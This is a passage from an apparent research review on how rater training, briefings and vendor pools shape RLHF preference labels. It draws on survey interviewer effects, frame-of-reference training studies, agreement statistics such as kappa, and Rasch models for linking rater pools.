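Interviewers can also distort the relationship between two answers. This matters for reward models because they learn the relationship between features of a response and raters' choices. Beullens and Loosveldt illustrate the distortion with invented data on 100 people whom two interviewers ask about calorie intake and body mass index. One interviewer obtains high answers to both questions and the other obtains low answers to both, so the combined answers show a much stronger link between diet and weight than really exists. They also found, in data from six rounds of the European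 Social Survey, that ignoring interviewers leads researchers to overestimate relationships and underestimate their uncertainty. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles from 2013 that used the survey and found no sign that any had considered interviewer effects.

Something similar could happen in preference data. Suppose one group of raters judges programming prompts under a trainer who favours thorough answers, and another judges everyday advice under a trainer who favours short ones. A reward model trained on both sets of labels would learn to favour longer answers for programming questions than for everyday advice, even though nobody had decided that it should.

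### What happens when interviewers' instructions change

The usual defence against interviewer effects is standardised interviewing, in which interviewers read each question exactly as written, follow up unclear answers without suggesting a reply, and record what people say. Olson and colleagues treat Fowler and Mangione's 1990 book as the standard account and say that training materials have hardly changed since. They note that few studies have tested how well training prepares interviewers to ask survey questions. Sun, Kistler and colleagues (2024), in *How Training Affects Interviewer Performance Over Time*, describe earlier findings on training as mixed.

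There is some evidence that training makes interviewers more consistent. Ackermann-Piek and colleagues credit Billiet and Loosveldt (1988) and Groves and McGonagle (2001) with showing that detailed training, along with adequate pay, reduces interviewer variance. Lower variance does not by itself mean greater accuracy, because interviewers who have all learned the same mistake would also be consistent.

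An experiment on how much interviewers may explain is closer to briefing. Under strict standardisation, an interviewer doesn't define unclear words. *Quantitative conversations*, an article on rapport in interviews, gives "please answer according to your understanding of this term" as a typical reply to a respondent who asks for clarification. In conversational interviewing, the interviewer may explain what the question means.

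Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, compared standardised and flexible interviewing in a laboratory. Professional telephone interviewers asked questions from three large government surveys, and respondents based their answers on fictional descriptions, so the researchers knew which answers were right. Both methods produced almost perfect accuracy when the descriptions clearly matched the concepts in the questions. When the match was less clear, flexible interviewing raised accuracy by almost 60%, whether respondents asked for help or interviewers offered it unasked.

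The result casts doubt on whether identical wording guarantees identical understanding. It also suggests that raters who can ask a trainer about hard cases will judge them more accurately than raters who have only the guidelines. But the benefit depends on the trainer knowing the intended meaning. If two trainers hold different standards, the differences would appear in the hard cases, where raters most need help. Survey researchers have a similar concern. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) noted in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects* that earlier work had shown conversational interviewing to reduce bias on complex questions, but had not examined whether it also made answers collected by the same interviewer more correlated. They ran a national face-to-face experiment to test this.

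### Separating the interviewer from the people interviewed

These correlations are hard to interpret if interviewers speak to different kinds of people. West, Elliott and colleagues (2021), in *The Anchoring Method*, imagine two telephone interviewers who work different shifts. One speaks to 50 people aged 65 or over, and the other to 150 younger people. Age group then correlates perfectly with the interviewer, but only because the two interviewers reached different people. An analyst who attributed this to the interviewers would wrongly conclude that the 200 answers about age carried only as much information as two.

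The best solution is interpenetrated assignment, in which researchers assign respondents to interviewers at random. A difference in answers between interviewers that is too large to be chance is then evidence of an interviewer effect. In practice, travel costs keep interviewers in their own areas, their shifts affect which respondents they find at home, and managers send experienced interviewers to difficult respondents. Some people also refuse to speak to one interviewer but would have spoken to another.

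When random assignment is missing, the anchoring method offers a partial substitute. The analyst picks a second variable, the anchor, that interviewers are unlikely to affect but that correlates with the answer under study. Age can serve as an anchor for self-reported health. The analyst then models both variables together for each respondent j of interviewer i:

anchorᵢⱼ = μ₁ + e₁ᵢⱼ

answerᵢⱼ = μ₂ + uᵢ + e₂ᵢⱼ

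The term uᵢ is the interviewer's effect and appears only in the second equation. The two error terms may be correlated. If an interviewer's respondents report poor health and are unusually old, the model can attribute part of the poor health to their age and less to the interviewer.

The journal version of *The anchoring method* (2022) applies this to a US telephone survey, with an anchor built from age, sex, race and college education. Before the correction, interviewers appeared to multiply the variance of mean self-reported health by an average of 2.06 across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. Anchoring reduced the figure to 1.51. A value of 1 would mean no interviewer effect, so about half of the apparent excess came from differences in which respondents each interviewer spoke to. Adding the same characteristics to the model as control variables, which is the more common approach,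 reduced the figure only to 1.85. Anchoring still depends on finding a good anchor and, according to the article's closing discussion, cannot replace random assignment, which also balances unmeasured characteristics.

The same problem arises when pools receive different prompts, as with the milder judgments of NVIDIA's multilingual pool. For programming tasks, a developer could try using automatic test results as an anchor, because no briefing can change whether code runs and raters presumably prefer code that does. An anchor for style is harder to find. Length is easy to measure, but the method assumes that the anchor relates to the answer in the same way for every interviewer, and briefings may change how raters respond to length.

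Statistical controls can also remove too much. Beullens and Loosveldt point out that interviewers in one area may have had the same training, briefings and local monitoring. An analyst who adjusts for area may therefore remove a real effect of that training. Similarly, if each vendor handles one language, adjusting for language removes the effect of whatever the vendor taught its raters.

Developers have an advantage over survey researchers because a pair of responses stays the same however many raters judge it, whereas interviewing the same person twice is practical only in some surveys. A developer can therefore assign pairs to rater pools at random, or send some pairs to every pool as linking items.

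### How far the analogy holds

In giving the judgment, a rater is more like a survey respondent than an interviewer. The trainer or team leader who explains the task and answers questions about it is more like the interviewer, who influences someone else's answer. Research on how supervisors influence interviewers would be especially relevant to rater pools, but Olson and colleagues list this among the subjects that still need study.

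Survey interviewers sometimes act as raters. *Rating neighborhoods for older adult health* had interviewers score the condition of the streets where participants lived. The scores depended most on whether the area was in the city or the suburbs, but the interviewers' averages also differed substantially. Eight interviewers differed significantly from the one used as a reference, and adjusting for residents' own ratings of their neighbourhoods hardly changed the gaps. Shared error can therefore arise when interviewers make the ratings themselves, as well as when they elicit other people's answers. These results don't show whether training affects ratings, because the comparison was between individual interviewers and not between groups with different instructions.

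Both levels can matter at once. For surveys in which several interviewers work in each area, *The anchoring method* gives a longer form of the design effect:

1 + ρₐ(JK − 1) + ρᵢ(K − 1)

J is the number of interviewers per area, K is the number of interviews each conducts, and ρₐ and ρᵢ are the shares of variance due to areas and to interviewers within them. The formula also applies to a pool of 20 raters who produce 500 labels each. If the pool accounts for 1% of the variance and individual raters for 2%, the design effect is about 111, of which the pool contributes 100 and the raters 10. The pool contributes more despite its smaller share of the variance because it affects all 10,000 labels, while each rater affects only 500. A developer who replaced inconsistent raters but kept the same trainer would be addressing the smaller contribution.

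A difference in training also suggests that pool effects could be larger than interviewer effects. Survey organisations train interviewers not to influence answers, so the correlations found in surveys are what remains after that effort. Rater training, such as frame-of-reference training, deliberately moves judgments towards a standard. If it succeeds, labels within a pool should become more alike, and if two pools learned different standards, successful training would widen the gap between them. Survey correlations are therefore a poor guide to the size of pool effects, though the same arithmetic applies to both kinds of effect.

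### A hypothesis about raters' shared state

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply this arithmetic to preference labels. They hypothesise that stressful or distressing working conditions change which responses raters prefer. For example, raters who spend weeks reading about abuse or self-harm might come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort over ones that move on to practical advice. Colleagues who share these conditions could shift together. The paper presents a theory and a plan for testing it, but no data of its own. Most of the evidence it cites on psychological strain comes from content moderation, where workers review harmful material, and little from preference ranking.

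In their model, raters in an ordinary state prefer a response with probability p₀, and a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose state changes that probability by δ. The overall preference rate is then p₀ + fδ. If a fifth of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response, the overall rate rises by 3 points. If raters would otherwise be evenly split, the gap between the two responses' reward scores would rise from zero to about 0.12.

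The paper distinguishes this shift from the correlation among raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters, each giving one label, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 labels are worth about 48 independent ones. The 3-point shift would be the same size if the correlation were zero, because correlation only makes the shift harder to estimate precisely. They chose these values for illustration and state that nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters in RLHF.

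The same equations would describe an unusual briefing, with f as the share of labels from the pool that received it and δ as its effect on choices. Strain would presumably build up with exposure to distressing material, while a new instruction could change labels as soon as raters received it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for sudden changes in labels around events such as revised guidelines or new vendor policies, and they would count drift as evidence for their hypothesis only if it persisted after allowing for changes in the guidelines. For research on briefings, the relevant drift is the part that coincides with those changes, provided that the prompts and the model producing the responses stayed the same.

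## How training gives raters a common standard

Much of the research on rater training comes from workplaces, where managers rate their staff. Without training, two managers can watch the same meeting and disagree about whether the person running it was decisive or rude. Frame-of-reference training, the most widely used remedy, teaches them a common standard through definitions, examples, practice ratings and feedback.

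### From avoiding errors to sharing a standard

An older method, rater error training, warns raters about common mistakes. Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud (2019), in *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?*, list several, including leniency (scoring everyone too high) and the halo effect (letting one impression colour every rating). Such warnings reduce these mistakes but can also make ratings less accurate. A manager trying to avoid the halo effect may mark an excellent employee down on something just to vary the scores. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, calls the result a biased response set, meaning a habit of scoring that doesn't depend on what the employee did.

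Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981, after error training had produced inconsistent results. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, participants in the original programme used a job description to work out what the job required, rated a fictitious employee and justified their ratings. The trainer then gave them the correct ratings, and the group debated why theirs differed.

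Gorman, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond rating accuracy*, describe a more recent, 45-minute version of the training. It prepared participants to rate executives who played a sales manager in a meeting with a subordinate. The trainer read out definitions of five dimensions (analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity) and the descriptions attached to points on each scale. The trainer then discussed examples of behaviour at different levels of performance. Signs of leadership, for instance, included stating the purpose of the meeting and asking the employee for input.

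Next, participants watched and rated a practice video of someone who did well on some dimensions and badly on others, so they could not score it correctly from a single overall impression. The group then discussed everyone's ratings, which were displayed on a whiteboard. Finally, the trainer explained why the person deserved a particular score, known as the target score, on each dimension. *Teaching raters to see*, a 2026 article on medical education, lists much the same steps and adds that raters should discuss the reasoning behind their ratings. A vendor that shows its raters worked comparisons and corrects their practice choices is following the same steps.

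### How large the effect is

Researchers usually measure accuracy by comparing a rater's scores with target scores from experts. They report the benefit of training as d, the difference in average accuracy between trained and untrained raters divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among raters. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the early studies, and Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many. According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, the average d for frame-of-reference training was 0.83 in the earlier review and 0.50 in the later one.

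If accuracy follows a normal distribution, a d of 0.83 means the average trained rater is more accurate than 80% of untrained raters. With a d of 0.50, the share is 69%. The later estimate, 0.50, is safer to use because it is based on more evidence. Roch's team suggested that the two reviews' results might differ because of their sample sizes, the number of effects they included and the way they measured accuracy.

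The choice of measure matters because raters can be inaccurate in several ways. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach divided the gap between a rater's scores and the target scores into four components. The table applies them to a rater who scores two responses on several dimensions, such as correctness and tone, and chooses the response with the higher weighted total.

| Component | The error it captures | Effect on the choice |
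|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Scoring everything too high or too low | None, because the error cancels |
| Differential elevation | Scoring one response too high across the board | Can reverse it |
| Stereotype accuracy | Scoring one dimension too high for every response | None, because the error cancels |
| Differential accuracy | Scoring one response too high on one dimension in particular | Can reverse it if the dimensions have unequal weights |

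Training that corrected only a rater's severity would therefore improve accuracy on a scoring task without changing any preference labels. Roch and colleagues found some of the largest improvements on an index that is relevant to comparisons. The index, developed by Walter Borman, measures how closely a rater's scores for different people rise and fall with the target scores. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, found that training reduced every error in the table except stereotype accuracy. However, *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, a Virginia Tech thesis, warns that Cronbach's components often hide underlying patterns of accuracy.

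### What changes after training

Gorman and colleagues examined where the variation in ratings came from instead of using accuracy scores. They pooled four studies, conducted between 2007 and 2012, that all used the 45-minute session. The 471 participants were undergraduates at three US universities, and most had never rated anyone's performance. The researchers had randomly assigned 302 of them to frame-of-reference training and 169 to a control session. The control session was equally long and covered the same definitions, but replaced the examples, practice and feedback with a general video about assessing performance.

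Each participant then watched two 15-minute videos and scored both executives from 1 to 5. Experienced assessors had previously rated one executive above average on most dimensions and the other below average. The variation in participants' scores broke down as follows.

| Source of variation | Trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Which executive the rater was scoring | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters' differing views of the gap between the executives | 13.0% | 22.8% |
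| Raters' general severity | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Training site | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Differences between sites in the gap between the executives | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Dimensions, including differences between sites | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Unexplained | 25.4% | 39.6% |

After training, the executive's performance explained 54.6% of the variation in ratings, compared with a third in the control group. The 54.6% would have been lower if the two executives had been closer in quality, so the difference between the groups is more informative than either figure alone.

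Averaged over the dimensions, trained raters scored the better executive about 1.0 points higher than the worse one, and untrained raters about 0.9 points higher. The standard deviation of this gap across raters was about 0.55 points with training and 0.74 without it. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a rough estimate is that 3% of trained raters and 11% of untrained raters would tend to prefer the worse executive.

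Training mattered mainly for judging poor performance. Trained and untrained raters gave the better executive almost identical scores, but trained raters gave the worse one an average overall rating of 2.67, compared with 2.94 from untrained raters. Gorman and colleagues suggest that people need training to recognise poor performance. They acknowledge that the control group may have been more generous because it had no practice video, and that the executives may have differed in other ways, such as age or attractiveness. Training also didn't bring every average closer to the experts' score. For the worse executive's leadership, the experts settled on 2.7, while untrained raters averaged 2.8 and trained raters 2.4.

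The site figures are encouraging for a developer who wants several vendors to teach the same standard. Different trainers ran the sessions at the three universities from the same written procedure, and the site explained only 0.3% of the variation after training. Training doesn't fully account for this result, because the site also explained little of the variation in the control group, which came from only two of the universities.

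After training, the gap between the two executives' ratings also varied slightly more across sites. The 1.7% in the table means that a site's gap typically differed from the average of 1.0 by about 0.2 points, which is far too small to reverse the ranking. Three sites are too few to estimate this variation reliably. Every trainer followed the same procedure, so the result doesn't show what happens when sites teach different standards.

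### Instruction, practice and feedback

Frame-of-reference training combines instruction in the standard with practice and feedback, and researchers disagree about which part works. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, tested the parts separately against a more demanding control group than earlier studies had used. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the gain. Instruction made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than the control group. The Virginia Tech thesis similarly found that feedback improved some types of accuracy even without a lecture.

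Cesare and Dickinson randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, to an extended version in which an expert also thought aloud while rating, or to no training. Within each condition, students practised on no videos, one or three. The next day everyone rated seven videotaped role plays on three dimensions, using a five-point scale. Untrained students' ratings averaged 0.43 points above the experts' ratings, compared with 0.18 after frame-of-reference training and 0.20 after the extended version. The amount of practice did not significantly affect the accuracy of the ratings.

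The two experiments probably differed in where instruction ended and feedback began. In Cesare and Dickinson's training, even students who did no practice ratings watched a demonstration video, learned the experts' scores for it and discussed the reasons for those scores, so they received much of what feedback provides. The untrained students who practised received no feedback. The training also lasted at least three and a half hours, while the basic control session took 30 minutes, so some of the training's advantage may have come from the extra time and attention.

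Both results are consistent with the idea that raters need to see experts' scores for real cases and the reasons for those scores. If so, two vendors could teach different standards from identical definitions by correcting practice ratings differently.

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues' own experiments also suggest that knowing a standard differs from applying it. They compared several types of training among 85 students and 42 employees. Instruction in the dimensions of performance, combined with frame-of-reference training, increased what participants knew about performance. But participants who also received error training and practice in observing behaviour gave the ratings of job tasks that were closest to the experts'. The student groups contained only 15 to 19 people each, so this ranking of programmes is tentative.

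### Raters who already have a standard

Students with no experience of rating have little to unlearn, but medical examiners, who watch trainee doctors take a history or examine a patient, often have firm ideas about what competence looks like. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of training for such examiners and similar assessors in other health professions. Most programmes that tried to align examiners' scoring used frame-of-reference methods, with inconsistent effects.

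In one study in the review, Watari's team trained physiotherapists in two 90-minute online discussions and found that they were still more accurate than a control group a month later. Physiotherapists who were already highly accurate before the training did not benefit. In another study, Weitz's team gave doctors a 90-minute workshop that made them stricter but had no measurable effect on their accuracy. Several other teams also found that trained examiners were stricter.

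Yeates's team ran a randomised trial with 171 examiners at 12 medical schools. In 35 minutes, the trained group watched an excellent and a borderline performance, received the benchmark scores with explanations, and discussed them. The training did not improve overall accuracy, but it made scores for a borderline performance more accurate and reduced the variation among examiners whose scores were furthest from the rest. This fits the earlier evidence that a briefing changes labels when it resolves a doubt that raters have. In preference data, the nearest equivalent to a borderline performance is a pair of responses with no obvious winner, so training would probably change the most labels on such pairs.

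Experienced raters can also reject the standard. For *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment* (2025), Edwards, Yeates and colleagues interviewed 16 examiners who had compared their own scores with a panel's. Some adjusted their expectations, while others dismissed the panel's score, particularly when they found its justification unconvincing. A doctor or programmer hired to judge a language model's answers might also dismiss guidelines that conflict with professional habits.

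### Whose scores count as true

Measuring accuracy requires someone to decide the right score. In Gorman's study, three graduate students with an average of three years' experience as assessors rated each video independently and then met to agree on final scores. Gorman and colleagues list several objections to treating such scores as the truth. Studies define true scores in different ways, experts often disagree with one another, and the difference between two sets of scores tends to be an unreliable measure.

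Measuring accuracy by agreement with experts also risks circularity. If the experts have a peculiar idea of leadership and the trainer teaches it, participants who adopt it will agree more closely with the experts, and the study will record an improvement in accuracy. This improvement shows that raters learned the standard, but not that the standard was correct.

Edwards and colleagues note that when two assessors differ, one of them may have made an error, or they may be experts with a legitimate difference of opinion. Clinical examinations usually treat the difference as error because they are meant to measure every candidate in the same way. For preference labels, how to interpret a difference depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. A target score is correct by definition only for raters who extend the designers' judgment.

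The objection matters less when the question is whether briefings can change raters' judgments. Agreement with the panel is then a reasonable measure, because it shows how closely raters follow the standard their trainers wanted them to use.

### Training two pools to different standards

Frame-of-reference training appears to work by changing what raters think good performance is. Gorman and Rentsch (2009), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy*, compared raters' schemas (their mental models of how the parts of performance fit together) with a reference schema. Trained raters' schemas were closer to the reference than the control group's, and raters with closer schemas also rated more accurately. The reference does not have to be a good one for this process to work. If two vendors train their raters equally well but to different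 standards, each pool should move towards its own vendor's standard and away from the other pool.

A simple model shows how this would affect disagreement. Suppose each rater's view of how much better response A is than response B is a weighted average of a personal opinion and the standard that the trainer taught, with weight w on the standard. Personal opinions have the same average in both pools and a standard deviation of σ, and the two standards differ by Δ. Then:

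gap between the pools' averages = wΔ

standard deviation within each pool = (1 − w)σ

Without training, w is 0 and the pools have the same average. Suppose the two standards differ by as much as a typical rater differs from the average, so that Δ = σ. At w = 0.5, the gap between the pools equals the standard deviation within each, and at w = 0.8 it is four times as large. Better training thus makes each pool more uniform but widens the gap between them.

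Individual raters from the two pools may still disagree less than they did before training. The average squared difference between a rater from one pool and a rater from the other is 2(1 − w)²σ² + w²Δ². In this example, it falls from 2σ² without training to 0.72σ² at w = 0.8 because the raters' personal opinions matter much less. But 89% of the remaining difference comes from the difference between the standards. Reward models trained on many labels average out most of the personal variation but not the difference between the pools.

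This conclusion is an inference, because the experiments on frame-of-reference training described here taught every trained rater the same standard. The closest direct evidence is Hatgis-Kessell's small experiment with delivery vehicles, in which two groups were taught different standards and each followed the one it was taught.

Examination boards face a similar problem when several sites run the same test. *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences* notes that examiners at different sites may have systematically different frames of reference, perhaps because local practice or ideas of competence vary. Researchers have rarely studied this because each site usually examines its own students, so a difference in scores could come from either the examiners or the students. The same ambiguity arises when each vendor's raters get their own prompts.

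Two pools with different briefings might still differ little if the training is weak. The mixed results among medical examiners suggest this could happen with short programmes and with specialists who hold firm views. Thampy and colleagues also found no clear pattern in how long the effects of training last. Two studies detected improvements a month after training, while Newble's early study found none after two months. A difference between pools could therefore shrink during a long project unless the vendors renew it by continuing to correct their raters' work.

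## Why good agreement within each pool can hide a conflict

A vendor can check its raters by giving several of them the same pairs of responses and comparing their choices. This exposes careless raters, but it can't reveal a conflict with another vendor's standard, because everyone in the comparison has had the same briefing. If two vendors teach different standards, each can report high agreement among its own raters while the two sets of labels conflict.

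### Agreement, accuracy and severity

Agreement is how often raters give the same answer. Accuracy is how often they give the answer the intended standard requires, which assumes someone is entitled to decide what that answer is. Severity is a rater's or pool's tendency to score everything lower than others do.

Raters can do well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners, analyses a German exam in which 18 trained raters marked 307 essays on a four-level scale. Agreement between pairs of raters ranged from 10% to 70%. One pair gave the same level to only 5 of 21 essays, but the more lenient rater never gave a lower level than the stricter one. They ranked the essays similarly and differed mainly in severity. The guide also describes an "agreement–accuracy paradox": high agreement doesn't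 imply accuracy, because two raters who are both too severe will agree with each other.

Asking raters to compare items instead of scoring them removes much of the problem of severity. When experts scored aesthetic quality for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Experts who compared pairs produced rankings that were closer to one another, but the share of comparisons they declared a tie still ranged from 0% to 26%.

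Raw agreement can be high by chance, so researchers often correct for this. Cohen's kappa is the chance-corrected agreement between two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for a group of any size. Kappa is calculated as follows:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For *PairPref* (2026), two people checked 200 pairs of test materials. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But because one person accepted everything, the agreement expected by chance is also 99.5%, and kappa is zero. Agreement on common cases is weak evidence of agreement on exceptions, and two briefings may conflict only on exceptions.

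A high kappa or alpha within one group does not rule out a conflict with another group. The three raters for *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful answers to programming requests, reached an alpha of 0.95 after they had discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chosen examples. This shows that they had learned to apply the same rules, but a second group that had worked out different rules could have scored just as well.

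### A conflict that neither pool can see

Suppose two pools judge the same 100 pairs of responses. Their briefings favour the same response in 70 pairs. In the other 30, one briefing favours the longer response and the other favours the shorter. Each rater follows their own pool's briefing 95% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the other raters.

Two raters from the same pool agree if both follow the standard or both depart from it:

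0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

Raters from different pools also agree 90.5% of the time on the 70 pairs where the standards coincide. On the other 30, they agree only if exactly one of them departs from the standard, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. Their overall agreement is:

0.70 × 90.5% + 0.30 × 9.5% = 66.2%

Quality checks within each pool show only the 90.5% agreement. To find the conflict, someone has to compare the two pools' labels on the same pairs. Correcting for chance within each pool doesn't reveal it. If each response is equally likely to win, kappa is 0.81 within each pool, which most researchers would consider good, and 0.32 across pools.

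The two pools have the same level of internal agreement but differ in accuracy. If the developer wanted longer responses on the 30 disputed pairs, the long-answer pool is 95% accurate and the short-answer pool is 68% accurate.

Collecting more labels raises agreement within each pool but doesn't resolve the conflict between pools. If three raters in each pool vote on every pair, the majority follows the pool's standard 99.3% of the time. Two such majorities from the same pool would agree on 98.6% of pairs, but majorities from different pools would agree on only 69.4%. Adding more raters to each vote brings agreement across pools closer to 70%, because the two standards agree on only 70% of pairs.

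An agreement figure for the combined data is also ambiguous. If the two pools are the same size and a developer compares raters without regard to pool, the raters will agree about 78% of the time. One pool with a single standard would produce the same figure if its raters followed that standard just under 88% of the time. Better quality control would help with careless raters, but it wouldn't reconcile two pools with different standards.

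Quality control can make a conflict harder to find. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper, used labels collected by the vendor Scale AI. Scale AI gave a few trusted raters a description of the task and collected items on which they agreed. It mixed these items into freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. This mainly enforced the trusted raters' understanding of the task, although Scale AI sometimes compared labels with a small number provided by the researchers.

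The researchers later checked a sample in which raters had chosen the best of four summaries, so chance agreement was 25%. Raters agreed with one another 46% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time, but a researcher and a rater agreed only 38% of the time. Two different standards would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the 38% has a margin of error of 5 points. On another task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, raters agreed with researchers at least as often as with one another.

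### Published agreement figures

Most published agreement figures are for choices between two responses, where guessing would produce 50%. The figures differ in whose choices they compare, which matters more here than how high they are.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that raters agreed with one another on 72% of the training comparisons. The researchers agreed among themselves on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can thus bring a group close to unanimity whether or not its answer is right.

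*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed on about 63% of about 320 pairs. The researchers had left the criteria largely to the raters and had not selected them for agreement. The low figure could reflect different standards, carelessness or hard pairs. Knowing how often members of each group agreed with one another on the same pairs would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

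OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports how often raters agreed with one another. The raters who supplied training data agreed 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so higher agreement did not depend on careful selection. The training raters came through both Upwork and Scale AI, and the overall 72.6% figure doesn't show whether raters from different suppliers agreed less than raters from the same one.

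Recent figures are in a similar range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43 overall, 0.50 for law and regulation, and 0.35 for the arts. The experts all came from one pool of 16, so agreement of about 70% is possible without any conflict between pools. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave raters detailed criteria for legal answers. A second check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs found agreement of around 80%, with a margin of error of about 10 points because the check covered fewer than 70 pairs.

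These figures don't show whether raters have become more consistent since 2020, because the tasks differ in difficulty. But they illustrate why a developer needs to measure agreement both within and across pools on the same pairs. Agreement of 66% across pools is alarming if raters within each pool agree 90% of the time, but unremarkable if they agree 67% of the time.

### Raters who agree with themselves

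Another common check is to ask a rater the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had originally called one response much better (74%) than when they had called it slightly better (59%). Some disagreement between raters therefore probably comes from inconsistency in individual raters' own judgments.

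But people can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. In *Nationwide validation of the CLEO tool*, 79 raters judged the value of hospital pharmacists' interventions on three dimensions. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.67 on every dimension, which the researchers considered poor. When 61 of the raters repeated the task two weeks later, their consistency with their own earlier ratings was above 0.60 on every dimension, which the researchers considered good. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but the raters seem to have had fairly stable views that differed from one another's. Those with at least ten years' experience agreed with each other even less than the full group did.

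Ghafouri and colleagues examined what happens when researchers favour consistent raters. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each rater, they compared the variation in scores across prompts on one theme, such as privacy, with the variation across randomly chosen prompts. They treated low variation within a theme as a sign of stable preferences. This measure is imperfect because prompts on the same theme can differ in harmfulness, and a discerning rater would score them differently.

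The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The earlier finding that filtering flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts depends on small panels. In simulations with five raters per prompt, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Filtering for consistency thus also selected raters with a stricter view of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

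Consistency checks cannot reveal a conflict between two clear briefings, because raters in both the long-answer and short-answer pools would repeat their own choices 90.5% of the time, assuming independent mistakes. The checks can reveal an unclear briefing, because raters will repeat their choices less often on the pairs it doesn't settle. They can also detect a change of briefing if the same people choose differently after receiving new instructions.

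Filtering for consistency could also favour one pool's standard by accident. Suppose the short-answer briefing is vague, so its raters follow it only 80% of the time. They would repeat their choices 68% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the long-answer pool. Removing inconsistent raters would mostly remove people from the short-answer pool, even if the developer wanted short answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for differences in interpretation through interviews with raters or differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether groups that otherwise judge alike diverge on particular items. That analysis requires the groups to have judged some of the same items.

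### Why the pools need linking items

Examination boards have a statistical method for separating the quality of candidates' work from the severity of the people who mark it. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), places both on one scale, along with the difficulty of the tasks:

ln [P(score k) / P(score k − 1)] = θₙ − δᵢ − λⱼ − τₖ

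The left side is the logarithm of the odds that rater j gives candidate n a score of k on task i, instead of the score just below it. The candidate's ability is θₙ, the task's difficulty is δᵢ and the rater's severity is λⱼ. The threshold τₖ is how hard it is to move up to score k. If a candidate has an even chance of the higher score from one rater, the chance is 27% with a rater who is one unit more severe. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also fits such models to scores that people and language models gave to summaries, with θ as the quality of a summary.

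The model works only if the data connect the raters. Suppose two pools score different sets of responses, and the second pool's scores are lower. Its raters may be more severe, or its responses may be worse. If an analyst adds 1 to the severity of every rater in the second pool and 1 to the quality of every response they scored, each difference θₙ − λⱼ stays the same, so the model fits the data equally well. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a manual page for software that fits these models, warns that for such data the program will report one of infinitely many equally likely solutions.

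A few shared items can remove the ambiguity. In the German exam, one of the 18 raters marked two essays from the workload of each of the other 17. Without that rater, the others would have split into three groups of seven, eight and two, and nobody could have compared severity between groups. In preference data, pairs that every pool judges could link the pools in the same way. Developers usually lack such pairs because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) notes, a single rater conventionally judges each pair.

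Uniform severity cancels out in comparisons, but a similar ambiguity remains. Let qₙ be how much better response A is than response B under a common standard, xₙ how much longer A is, and b the extra weight that a pool's briefing gives to length:

ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)] = qₙ + bxₙ

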